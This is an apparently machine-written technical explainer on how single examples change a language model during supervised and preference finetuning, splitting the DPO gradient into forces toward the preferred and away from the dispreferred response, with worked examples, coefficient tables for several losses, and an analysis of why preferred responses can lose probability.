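# How single training examples change a language model: splitting the gradient in preference and supervised finetuning

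## What one training example does to a language model

Finetuning trains a language model further on a comparatively small set of examples, after the model has learned from a very large body of text. In supervised finetuning (SFT), each example is a prompt with one response for the model to imitate. In preference finetuning, each example is a prompt with two responses, one of which a person or another model has judged better. Developers usually run SFT first and preference finetuning second.

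The two responses in a preference pair can be nearly the same. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a pair from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, in which the preferred response is "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" and the dispreferred one is "Dan got coke out of the cooler". Training on that pair changes the model's parameters, often billions of them, by small amounts. Learning dynamics is the study of how such a change affects the model's probability of giving each of these responses, and every other possible response. The change follows a gradient, which, for a preference pair, splits exactly into a push towards the preferred response and a push away from the dispreferred one.

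### From a prompt to a probability

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$, a neural network computes a hidden embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. A matrix then converts the hidden embedding into logits, one number $z_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token:

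$$\pi_\theta(v\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model and $\theta$ stands for all its parameters. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change them. They sum to one, so a token can become more likely only if at least one other token becomes less likely.

For a whole response $y$, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each computed after the model has read the tokens before it. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

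$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_k\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})$$

Large negative log-probabilities are normal. For example, a hundred-token response in which every token has probability one half has a log-probability of about −69. Changes are easier to interpret, because a fall of 1 divides the probability by about 2.7. A response the model didn't write also has a log-probability, since anyone can feed the model the text token by token and read off the probability of each next token.

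### The two losses

Training lowers a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on an example. For SFT the loss is the negative log-probability of the response:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{SFT}}=-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

It falls exactly when that response becomes likelier.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a widely used way of training on pairs. Before it, developers generally fitted a separate reward model to human comparisons and then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward of the language model's answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the same objective leads to a loss on the language model alone. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the dispreferred one (winner and loser), the loss for one pair is

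$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\underbrace{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}_{\text{margin}}-\underbrace{\big(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)\big)}_{\text{margin under the reference model}}\big]\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually of the model as it stood after SFT. The whole square bracket is the reference-adjusted margin: how much further apart the two responses now stand than they did in the reference model. Since training leaves the reference model alone, its terms are constants. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about the reward objective behind DPO, in which only the trained model's probabilities depend on the parameters.

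The number $\beta$ sets how closely the trained model stays to the reference model. In the reward objective, it multiplies a penalty for moving away from the reference. In the loss, it multiplies the adjusted margin, so when $\beta$ is large, a modest gain in margin brings the loss near zero and the gradient shrinks early. At the start of training, the two models are identical, so the adjusted margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693, for any $\beta$.

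The source of the two responses also matters. On-policy responses are sampled from the model being trained, while off-policy responses come from elsewhere, such as another model, a human writer or an old dataset. The original DPO recipe samples both responses from the reference model, though Rafailov and colleagues expected practitioners to reuse public datasets, and many do. Pairs sampled from the reference model are on-policy at the first step and become less so as the trained model diverges from it. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reserves the term "on-policy" for methods that keep drawing fresh samples, and classes standard DPO as offline. For Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, the important difference is how probable the responses are under the model. A model tends to give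 its own samples a fairly high probability, but it may hardly ever produce either response in an off-policy pair.

### What one gradient step does

The gradient of a function is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. Gradient descent moves the parameters a small step against the gradient of the loss, with a learning rate $\eta$ that sets the length of the step:

$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal L$$

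To find out what this step does to some response $y$, which need not be in the training data at all, take the gradient of that response's log-probability and form its inner product with the parameter change (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up):

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\approx\langle\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),\,\Delta\theta\rangle$$

A positive result means the response becomes more likely. The result is a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the log-probability as changing linearly over the step, and its error shrinks with the square of the step size. Ren and Sutherland base their analysis on this approximation, as do Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*.

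Suppose a model has two parameters, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and can answer a prompt with one of three tokens, A, B or C, whose logits are $\theta_1$, $2\theta_1+\theta_2$ and $-3\theta_1-\theta_2$. Both parameters start at zero, so each answer has probability one third. The gradient of an answer's log-probability is the gradient of its own logit minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients. That average is zero here, so the gradients are $(1,0)$ for A, $(2,1)$ for B and $(-3,-1)$ for C.

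An SFT step on A with $\eta=0.1$ follows A's own gradient and moves the parameters by $(0.1,0)$. The inner products predict changes in log-probability of +0.1 for A, +0.2 for B and −0.3 for C. Recomputing the softmax gives +0.078, +0.178 and −0.322, so the predictions have the right signs but are each about 0.022 too high. With $\eta=0.01$, the predicted change for A is +0.01 and the true change is +0.0098, an error almost a hundred times smaller. B's log-probability rises more than A's in both cases, even though B was not in the training example.

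Now we start again from zero and take a DPO step that prefers A to B, with the starting model as reference, $\beta=0.2$ and $\eta=0.1$. The step is $\eta\beta/2=0.01$ times the difference between A's gradient and B's, or $(-0.01,-0.01)$.

| Answer | Predicted change in log-probability | True change |
|---|---|---|
| A (preferred) | −0.01 | −0.0104 |
| B (dispreferred) | −0.03 | −0.0304 |
| C (in neither role) | +0.04 | +0.0396 |

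The step increased the margin by 0.02 and reduced the loss from 0.6931 to 0.6911, so it succeeded by the training objective. But it also made the preferred answer less likely, and the only answer that became more likely was an unlabelled one.

### The puzzle of the falling preferred response

Real models do this too, as several groups reported in 2024. Pal and colleagues, as summarised by Yuan and colleagues, found that preferred responses became less likely during DPO on datasets where the two responses in each pair differed by only a few edits. In *From $r$ to $Q^*$*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B, an open research model, to summarise Reddit posts. When they ran SFT before DPO, both responses lost probability relative to the reference model while the margin between them grew. Tajwar and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on the AlpacaFarm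 dataset and found that the log-probabilities of both responses in held-out pairs fell throughout DPO. SFT on the preferred responses alone raised both, even though it never trained on the dispreferred ones. Ren and Sutherland also saw both responses become less likely under DPO, and add that the target of SFT rarely loses probability.

The log-probability of preferred responses can fall a long way during training. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports this for GPT-2 Medium, a small older model, trained on 100 pairs from a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. Between the first epoch (one pass through the pairs) and the thousandth, the average log-probability of a preferred response fell from −247.2 to −308.3, with more than half of the drop occurring by epoch 100. The average for dispreferred responses fell much further, from −258.9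 to −436.9, so the margin between the two widened from 11.7 to 128.6.

A drop of 61 in log-probability divides the probability of a typical preferred response by more than $10^{26}$. This drop followed a thousand passes over a hundred pairs, which is far from normal practice. But Yang and colleagues found that ordinary DPO training also lowered the average log-probability of both responses on held-out test data, which suggests that overtraining is not the only cause. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (February 2026) cites eleven papers for DPO's tendency to drive both probabilities towards zero.

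This is only a tendency. When Tajwar and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, the log-probability of the preferred response rose and that of the dispreferred one fell, as intended. They attribute this to sufficient model capacity and to the greater difference between responses in that dataset, which may pair a GPT-4 answer with a GPT-3.5 answer. Their comparison changes the model and the data at once, so it cannot separate the two effects. On a summarisation dataset, Yuan and colleagues found that both log-probabilities trended upwards in one run and downwards in another.

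The DPO loss depends on the two log-probabilities only through their difference, so it can fall even when the preferred response becomes less likely. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. If the preferred response gains 10 in log-probability and the dispreferred one loses 10, the adjusted margin is 20 and the loss is about 0.127. If the preferred response loses 10 and the dispreferred one loses 30, the margin and the loss are the same. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, distinguish three routes to a larger margin: both responses rise and the preferred one rises faster, both fall and the preferred one falls more slowly, or the preferred one holds or rises while the other falls. Most people who choose DPO have the third route in mind, but the loss doesn't favor it over the other two.

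In supervised finetuning (SFT), the loss is the negative log-probability of the target. To first order, a gradient step on one example therefore raises the target's log-probability by the learning rate $\eta$ times the squared length of its gradient, which is never negative. The log-probability can fall only if the step is too large for this approximation to hold or if updates on other examples lower it.

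Rafailov and colleagues, in the original DPO paper, labelled one term of the DPO gradient as increasing the likelihood of the preferred response and the other as decreasing that of the dispreferred one, which gave readers some reason to expect training to do both. Each label is correct for its term alone, but a training step applies both terms to the same parameters, and the two-parameter model shows how the second can outweigh the first.

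The loss allows the log-probability of preferred responses to fall, but this does not explain why it falls so often. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues proposed an explanation based on the choice of reference model. The change in log-probability, averaged over responses the reference model would itself produce, equals minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reference and the trained model. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is never negative, so any movement away from the reference lowers the log-probability of those responses on average. By this argument, if developers built the reference model by SFT on the preferred responses, the log-probability of the preferred responses must fall on average. In their run without prior SFT, it stayed above its starting level. Tajwar and colleagues object that the argument requires the reference model's distribution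 to match that of the preferred responses exactly. Typical training does not meet this condition, and the fall occurs anyway.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists other proposed causes of the fall in the preferred response's probability: similarity between the two responses, limited model capacity, many training examples, and a side effect of pushing down unlikely outputs through a softmax. These could all be true together, but not all of them are necessary, because Razin and colleagues produced the fall with a single prompt and one-token responses. They named it likelihood displacement.

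How much a fall in the preferred response's log-probability matters depends on the data. Tajwar and colleagues found that DPO improved the reward of the model's answers more than SFT on the preferred responses did, even in the AlpacaFarm setting, where the log-probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses fell. A fall therefore doesn't prove that the model got worse. Yuan and colleagues worry about cases where the model should produce the preferred response, such as correct mathematics or code, or an answer from a stronger model. Few answers are correct in these cases, so probability that leaves the preferred response is likely to move to a wrong one.

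The first step in finding the cause is to write the gradient as its two pushes, which every later calculation uses. Inner products then predict whether each response in the pair will become more or less likely. The same calculation also works for responses outside the training data, first under SFT, which has a single push, and then under DPO, where pushing down an unlikely response moves probability to unexpected places. The next steps are to find the training examples that contribute most and to test the explanation by changing one push while leaving the other alone. The last step is to check the explanation against real training runs, which take thousands of steps and mix many examples in each.

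## Writing the gradient as two forces

The parameters of a language model enter the DPO loss through only two numbers, the log-probabilities of the two responses. Write $\ell_w=\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ for the preferred response and $\ell_l=\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ for the dispreferred one. For any loss $\mathcal L(\ell_w,\ell_l)$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L=\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial \ell_w}\,\nabla_\theta \ell_w+\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial \ell_l}\,\nabla_\theta \ell_l$$

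The two gradients on the right are the score vectors, $s_w$ and $s_l$. Each has one entry per parameter and points in the direction that raises its response's log-probability fastest. Chen and colleagues name the two slopes incentive coefficients and define them as $d_w=-\partial\mathcal L/\partial \ell_w$ and $d_l=\partial\mathcal L/\partial \ell_l$, so that both are normally positive. The descent direction is therefore

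$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal L=d_w\,s_w-d_l\,s_l$$

The first term is the force towards the preferred response, and the second is the force away from the dispreferred one. Yuan and colleagues had already derived the two coefficients for margin-based losses, and Chen and colleagues extended the formula to losses that treat each response separately. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a longer work that uses the name "force analysis" for its method, also splits the DPO update into one part from each response.

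The split is exact because the chain rule is an identity. It holds for a network of any size at any point in training. We need the first-order approximation only to estimate how a finite step changes a log-probability. For a batch of pairs, the gradient is the average of the pairs' gradients, so each of the two forces is also an average over the pairs.

The score vectors depend on the model's current parameters and the text of the two responses, but not on the loss, which determines only the two coefficients. So for one pair, every loss of this kind moves the parameters within the same plane, which contains $s_w$ and $s_l$, even if the model has billions of parameters. This is true at a given set of parameters. Training the same model with two different losses will produce different steps, after which the score vectors will also differ.

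### The coefficients of six losses

The table below gives the coefficients for SFT, DPO and four other losses. IPO (identity preference optimization) trains the model toward a fixed margin $\tau$. SimPO (simple preference optimization) drops the reference model and divides each log-probability by the response's length. CPO (contrastive preference optimization) also drops the reference model and adds an SFT term on the preferred response. DIL-BCE comes from work on imitation learning and has a separate term for each response.

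Here $m$ is the margin and $\tilde m$ is the reference-adjusted margin. The terms $\tilde \ell_w$ and $\tilde \ell_l$ are the two log-probabilities minus their values under the reference model. For SimPO, $m_{\text{norm}}=\beta \ell_w/|y_w|-\beta \ell_l/|y_l|$, where $|y|$ is a response's length in tokens. The remaining Greek letters are settings the developer chooses.

| Loss | Formula for one pair | $d_w$ | $d_l$ |
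|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | $-\ell_w$ | $1$ | $0$ |
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta\tilde m)$ | $\beta\sigma(-\beta\tilde m)$ | $\beta\sigma(-\beta\tilde m)$ |
| IPO | $(\tilde m-\tau)^2$ | $2(\tau-\tilde m)$ | $2(\tau-\tilde m)$ |
| SimPO | $-\log\sigma(m_{\text{norm}}-\gamma)$ | $\frac{\beta}{\lvert y_w\rvert}\sigma(\gamma-m_{\text{norm}})$ | $\frac{\beta}{\lvert y_l\rvert}\sigma(\gamma-m_{\text{norm}})$ |
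| CPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta m)-\lambda \ell_w$ | $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)+\lambda$ | $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$ |
| DIL-BCE | $\log(1+e^{-\tilde \ell_w})+\log(1+e^{\tilde \ell_l})$ | $\sigma(-\tilde \ell_w)$ | $\sigma(\tilde \ell_l)$ |

Most of these entries follow from the fact that the derivative of $-\log\sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$. For DPO, $u=\beta\tilde m$, which rises by $\beta$ for each unit of $\ell_w$ and falls by $\beta$ for each unit of $\ell_l$, so both coefficients are $\beta\sigma(-\beta\tilde m)$. For SimPO, these changes in $u$ are $\beta/|y_w|$ and $\beta/|y_l|$. The extra term in CPO adds $\lambda$ to $d_w$ and nothing to $d_l$. Both terms of DIL-BCE also have the form $-\log\sigma(u)$, since $\log(1+e^{-u})=-\log\sigma(u)$. The SFT and IPO entries need only the power rule.

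It's worth redoing these derivatives before relying on a published formula, because some published IPO formulas contain errors. The version in Yuan and colleagues appears to lack a minus sign, and as printed it would drive the margin away from its target. Ren and Sutherland give IPO a coefficient of $\beta(1-a)$, where $a$ is the adjusted margin minus the target. This coefficient equals $\beta$ when the margin is exactly on target, but the derivative of a squared error is zero there.

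With equal coefficients, as in DPO and IPO, the update is a single number times $s_w-s_l$. The loss can rescale or reverse this step, but it cannot weight one response more heavily than the other. The step does reverse in IPO. The original IPO loss sets $\tau=1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 when $\beta=0.1$. Beyond an adjusted margin of 5, both coefficients become negative, so the update pushes the preferred response down and the dispreferred one up. At a margin of 5, DPO still pushes the two apart, with a coefficient of about 0.038.

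SimPO and CPO have unequal coefficients. In SimPO, the ratio $d_w/d_l$ is always $|y_l|/|y_w|$, so a preferred response twice as long as the dispreferred one gets half its coefficient. In CPO, the ratio changes during training. As the margin grows, $d_l$ approaches zero and $d_w$ approaches $\lambda$, so the update approaches SFT on the preferred response.

An implementation may not use the same coefficients as the original paper. Yuan and colleagues note that TRL, a popular open-source training library, averages log-probabilities over tokens in its version of IPO. Averaging divides $d_w$ by $|y_w|$ and $d_l$ by $|y_l|$, so the coefficients are no longer equal when the two lengths differ.

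In DIL-BCE, $d_w$ depends only on the preferred response and $d_l$ only on the dispreferred one. If both responses have lost 3 in log-probability since the start of training, the adjusted margin is still zero, so DPO with $\beta=0.1$ still gives each a coefficient of 0.05, as it did at the first step. In DIL-BCE, both coefficients started at 0.5, but now $d_w\approx0.95$ and $d_l\approx0.05$. It has almost stopped pushing the dispreferred response down and is pushing the preferred one up about twice as hard as before. The two log-probabilities still don't move independently, because both forces act on the same parameters.

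### How $\beta$ changes the push in DPO

With $\beta=0.1$, the DPO coefficient is 0.05 at an adjusted margin of 0, about 0.027 at a margin of 10 and about 0.0018 at 40. We can check the middle value by raising the margin from 10 to 10.1, which lowers the loss from 0.3133 to 0.3106, a drop of about 0.027 per unit of margin. Pairs that the model already separates well therefore contribute little to the batch gradient. At negative margins the coefficient rises but never exceeds $\beta$.

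| Adjusted margin | $\beta=0.05$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.031 | 0.073 | 0.497 |
| 0 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| 40 | 0.006 | 0.002 | about $10^{-9}$ |

A larger $\beta$ strengthens the update when the margin $\tilde m$ is negative, but at positive margins it weakens the update only once $\beta\tilde m$ exceeds about 1.28. Ren and Sutherland state that it weakens the update when the margin is positive, without this threshold. The threshold arises because $\beta$ appears twice in $\beta\sigma(-\beta\tilde m)$: as a multiplier, which strengthens the update, and inside the logistic function, where it weakens the update at positive margins. At a margin of 10, the update is strongest at a $\beta$ of about 0.128, so raising $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.1 strengthens it. At a margin of 40, the update is strongest at about 0.032, so raising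 $\beta$ from 0.05 weakens it.

### From responses to tokens

A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so its score vector is too:

$$s_w=\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})$$

*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that DPO multiplies every term of this sum by the same scalar. The word that makes an answer wrong and the comma after it get the same coefficient, so any difference between their effects must come from their gradients.

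The size of those gradients depends largely on how well the model already predicts each token. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives the slope of the DPO loss with respect to the logit of each vocabulary entry $v$ at position $t$ of the preferred response:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial z_{w,t,v}}=\beta\sigma(-\beta\tilde m)\big(\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{w,<t})-\mathbb 1[v=y_{w,t}]\big)$$

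The bracket is the residual, which is the predicted probability minus the target. The target is 1 for the token that occurs and 0 for every other token. The expression for the dispreferred response is the same but with the opposite sign. In SFT, the bracket has a coefficient of 1.

If the model gives the actual token a probability of 0.9, the residual at that token is −0.1 and the residuals at all other tokens add up to +0.1. At a probability of 0.01, these become −0.99 and +0.99. So a likely token produces a weak push, while an unlikely one produces a push close to the maximum. In a response of 100 tokens, where 95 have probability 0.99 and 5 have probability 0.05, the likely tokens contribute $95\times0.01=0.95$ to the total size of the residuals at the actual tokens. The unlikely ones contribute $5\times0.95=4.75$, or five sixths of the total.

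Residuals are slopes with respect to logits, which backpropagation then carries through the network to the parameters. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) found that during reinforcement learning, the length of a token's gradient over all parameters was roughly proportional to one minus the token's probability. That training used rewards, not preference pairs, but the gradient of a token's log-probability is the same in both. According to the paper, the gradients of likely tokens are equally important and should not be ignored. Many small gradients can add up to a large one if they point the same way, and a few large gradients can cancel each other.

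*InfoPO* (2025), by contrast, overstates the force on unlikely responses. It writes the DPO gradient with a factor of one over the response's probability, and concludes that the gradient becomes extremely large as a rejected response's probability approaches zero. But that factor multiplies the gradient of the probability, which shrinks as the probability does. In terms of logits, the residual at one token has length at most $\sqrt2$. If the preferred response keeps its probability while the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the margin also grows without limit and the DPO coefficient goes to zero. An unlikely response does produce a stronger force than a likely one at the same margin, but that force is bounded.

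When two responses begin with the same tokens, those tokens have the same context and so the same gradients, which cancel exactly if their coefficients are equal. Both answers in the UltraFeedback pair about the coke begin with "Dan", so that first token contributes no push under DPO, while a push of $\lambda$ towards it remains under CPO. After the responses diverge, their contexts differ, so the gradients of even identical words no longer cancel exactly.

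Yuan and colleagues compared gradients token by token in GPT-2 small, which they trained to label the sentiment of tweets. The two responses to each tweet differed only in the word "positive" or "negative". The gradients of those two words had a negative inner product. The gradients of the words the responses shared were much more alike, and for some tokens their cosine similarity (the inner product divided by the product of the two lengths) was close to 1. Splitting a force by token can therefore show which words produce an effect, while splitting by whole response shows only which response produces it.

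Some losses give tokens unequal weights. Chen and colleagues show that in one of these, token-importance DPO, the coefficients have the same form as in DPO, but each score vector becomes a weighted sum over tokens. The loss therefore affects the directions as well as the two coefficients. Token-level DPO also affects the directions, because it adds a divergence from the reference model to the dispreferred side. The gradient still splits into two forces, but $s_l$ is no longer the gradient of a log-probability alone.

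### Computing the forces

For a single pair, the calculation takes two backward passes. The first runs the model on the prompt with the preferred response, sums the log-probabilities of only the response tokens, and backpropagates from that sum to get $s_w$. After copying $s_w$ and clearing the gradients, the same steps with the dispreferred response give $s_l$. The two log-probabilities, together with the stored values from the reference model, give $d_w$ and $d_l$. Dropout and other random features should be off, since otherwise the two passes run through slightly different networks. As a check, backpropagating once from the ordinary loss should give $-(d_ws_w-d_ls_l)$ up to rounding error.

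*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) gives the two forces directly by treating the DPO coefficient as a constant during differentiation. It splits the loss into a positive part, which contains only the preferred response, and a negative part, which contains only the dispreferred one. The gradients of the two parts add up to the DPO gradient, though their values do not add up to the DPO loss. For a whole batch, two backward passes give the combined force from each side. The same split applies to online DPO, which draws new pairs from the model during training, as long as the sampled pairs stay fixed during the update.

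Computing the two forces takes little more work than ordinary training, because a normal DPO step already backpropagates through both responses. Computing them separately for every pair is slower, because the hardware can't process many pairs at once. Storage is a larger problem, since a full gradient for a model with seven billion parameters takes 28 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The two score vectors therefore take 56 gigabytes for a single pair and 56 terabytes for a thousand pairs.

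The squared lengths of $s_w$ and $s_l$, their inner product, and the two coefficients are enough to calculate the first-order effect of a pair on its own two responses, so there is often no need to keep the vectors. Comparing pairs with one another, or with a response outside the training data, requires the vectors or some compressed form of them.

The simplest way to shrink the score vectors is to use an adapter. LoRA, a common finetuning method, freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices alongside them. If the adapter has 20 million parameters, a score vector takes 80 megabytes, and a thousand pairs, with two vectors each, take 160 gigabytes. When training changes only the adapter, the smaller vectors lose no information about the update, because the frozen weights don't move.

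Chen and colleagues approximate the calculation using only some of the trainable layers, namely the output layer in full finetuning and the last adapter layers in LoRA. The output layer takes especially little compute because a token's gradient there is the product of its residual and the hidden embedding, both available before any backward pass through the rest of the network. On Mistral-7B, they compared the approximation with the calculation using all trainable parameters, looking at a range that depends on the ratio of the two lengths and the angle between the score vectors. The results matched closely for both DPO and DIL-BCE. This supports using the approximation for those quantities, but it doesn't show that the output layer is enough to predict how one pair affects another.

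They also estimated how long training takes when it computes these output-layer lengths and uses them to rebalance the two forces. Averaged over eight losses, the time rose from 11 hours to 11 hours 22 minutes for Mistral-7B with an adapter, and from 50 to 59 minutes for Pythia-410M with full finetuning. For Pythia-2.8B it fell by five minutes, which must be noise. None of these runs stored full gradients, and training that does would take at least this long.

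Random projection compresses the vectors further by multiplying every gradient by the same random matrix, which reduces it to a few thousand numbers while roughly preserving inner products. With 8,192 numbers per gradient, a thousand pairs fit in about 66 megabytes, and the typical error in a cosine similarity is about 0.01. Similarities much smaller than that can't be distinguished from the error. A dense random matrix for seven billion parameters would have 57 trillion entries, and applying it would take longer than the backward pass for a response of ordinary length, so the technique combines well with adapters, which have far fewer parameters.

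Most developers train with AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's gradient by a running measure of its past size, so the actual step is not $\eta(d_ws_w-d_ls_l)$. The split stays additive if we apply the same rescaling to both forces, using the value of the running measure that the optimizer used for that step.

### Splitting along a base gradient

The gradient can also be split by direction. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective*, trained a model to pick out and explain technical terms in online product descriptions. Their reinforcement learning had several goals, some of which conflicted. They take the gradient of a basic goal, such as accuracy, and divide the gradient of a user preference into a component parallel to it and a component orthogonal to it:

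$$g_{\text{pref}}=g_{\text{pref}}^{\parallel}+g_{\text{pref}}^{\perp},\qquad g_{\text{pref}}^{\parallel}=\frac{\langle g_{\text{pref}},g_{\text{base}}\rangle}{\|g_{\text{base}}\|^2}\,g_{\text{base}}$$

To first order, a step along the orthogonal component leaves the basic goal unchanged, so the parallel component measures how much the preference helps or harms that goal. The split by response instead shows which answer a push comes from.

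The result depends on which gradient serves as the base, because the base keeps everything the two gradients share. Rewriting a gradient this way doesn't by itself change the update. Mao and colleagues convert the combined gradient to orthogonal coordinates and back, so their method alters training only when it clips some of those coordinates. Their model beat a standard reinforcement-learning baseline on completeness and accuracy, but they had also changed the rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the projection.

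The same split is useful within a preference pair, with $s_w$ as the base. In the earlier two-parameter model, A's gradient was $(1,0)$ and B's was $(2,1)$. B's gradient splits into $(2,0)$, which is parallel to A's, and $(0,1)$, which is orthogonal to it. DPO adds A's gradient and subtracts B's, so the sum along A's direction is $1-2=-1$. A lost probability because, along this direction, the force away from B was twice as large as the force towards A and opposite to it.

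## Predicting whether each response becomes more or less likely

The comparison that explained A's fall in the two-parameter model works for any pair in a model of any size. A gradient step moves the parameters by $\Delta\theta=\eta(d_ws_w-d_ls_l)$, and the inner product of this movement with each score vector gives the first-order change in that response's log-probability:

$$\Delta\ell_w\approx\eta\big(d_w\|s_w\|^2-d_l\langle s_w,s_l\rangle\big)$$

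$$\Delta\ell_l\approx\eta\big(d_w\langle s_w,s_l\rangle-d_l\|s_l\|^2\big)$$

The equation for each response has one term from its own force and one from the other response's force. If the inner product $\langle s_w,s_l\rangle$ is zero, the second term is zero and the two responses move independently. If it is negative, pushing the dispreferred response down also raises the preferred one. If it is positive, pushing the dispreferred response down also lowers the preferred one, and pushing the preferred response up also raises the dispreferred one. Yuan and colleagues named this dependence gradient entanglement. Chen and colleagues derive the same two equations for gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, where the equations are exact.

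In the two-parameter model, $\|s_w\|^2=1$, $\|s_l\|^2=5$ and their inner product is 2. With equal coefficients, the changes are proportional to $1-2=-1$ and $2-5=-3$. These match the −0.01 and −0.03 in the earlier table.

### Three outcomes under DPO

DPO gives both responses the same positive coefficient $d$. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the change in the margin:

$$\Delta m\approx\eta d\big(\|s_w\|^2-2\langle s_w,s_l\rangle+\|s_l\|^2\big)=\eta d\,\|s_w-s_l\|^2$$

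To first order, a DPO step on a pair cannot shrink that pair's margin, because the change in margin is proportional to the squared length of the difference between the two score vectors. The margin stays the same only if those vectors are identical. The same holds for IPO below its target margin, but above the target the step reverses.

Suppose $\|s_w\|^2=4$, $\|s_l\|^2=9$ and the inner product of $s_w$ and $s_l$ is 5. Under DPO, the log-probability of the preferred response changes by $(4-5)\eta d=-\eta d$, and that of the dispreferred response changes by $(5-9)\eta d=-4\eta d$. Both responses become less likely, but the margin between them grows by $3\eta d$.

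We can see why by drawing the vectors in a plane. If $s_w$ is $(2,0)$, then $s_l$ is about $(2.5,1.66)$. The dispreferred score vector $s_l$ has a component of 2.5 along the preferred score vector $s_w$, which has length only 2. Subtracting $s_l$ from $s_w$ therefore leaves a step of −0.5 in the direction of $s_w$.

Different inner products and lengths give the three cases that Yuan and colleagues list for DPO. The changes below are in units of $\eta d$.

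| Inner product | $\|s_w\|^2$, $\|s_l\|^2$, $\langle s_w,s_l\rangle$ | Change in $\ell_w$ | Change in $\ell_l$ | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below both squared lengths | 4, 9, 3 | +1 | −6 | +7 |
| Above $\|s_w\|^2$ only | 4, 9, 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| Above $\|s_l\|^2$ only | 9, 4, 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

The fourth combination, in which the preferred response becomes less likely and the dispreferred one more likely, can't happen because it would shrink the margin.

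Equivalently, under DPO the preferred response becomes less likely exactly when the cosine similarity $\rho$ between the two score vectors exceeds the ratio of their lengths, $\|s_w\|/\|s_l\|$. In the running example, $\rho=5/6$ exceeds the ratio of 2/3, so the preferred response becomes less likely. Since a cosine is never more than 1, this can happen only if the dispreferred response has the longer score vector, however similar the two vectors' directions are.

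In DPO, neither response can move the wrong way if the two score vectors have equal lengths, however similar the vectors are. If one vector is 5% shorter than the other, a response moves the wrong way only when the cosine between them exceeds 0.95. Yuan and colleagues therefore go too far for DPO when they write that one of the two responses is likely to move the wrong way when the score vectors have similar lengths and a positive correlation.

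They also report that the dispreferred response often has the longer score vector in practice, which would make a joint fall more common than a joint rise. This may be because unlikely tokens produce larger residuals than likely ones, so a response that training has already pushed down tends to have a longer score vector than before. As DPO pushes the dispreferred response down, a smaller cosine is enough for the next step to lower the preferred response too. The coefficient $d$ shrinks as the margin grows, which makes the steps smaller but doesn't change their signs.

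Preferred and dispreferred responses can both become much less likely during training. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, trained Pythia-410M on Anthropic's dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred responses by 11.90 and of dispreferred ones by 26.35, so the margin grew by 14.45. IPO, which also has equal coefficients in its original form, lowered the log-probability of preferred responses by only 0.95 while the margin grew by 8.48. The changes have the same sign under both losses, as we would expect from the equations when the score vectors are similar, but their sizes differ greatly. IPO stops widening a pair's margin once it reaches the target, which probably explains part of the difference.

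### The range of coefficients that separates the pair

DPO fixes the ratio $d_w/d_l$ at 1. Other losses don't, and the two equations show which ratios raise the preferred response and lower the dispreferred one. When the inner product is positive, the preferred response holds or rises if

$$\frac{d_w}{d_l}\ge\frac{\langle s_w,s_l\rangle}{\|s_w\|^2}$$

and the dispreferred response holds or falls if

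$$\frac{d_w}{d_l}\le\frac{\|s_l\|^2}{\langle s_w,s_l\rangle}$$

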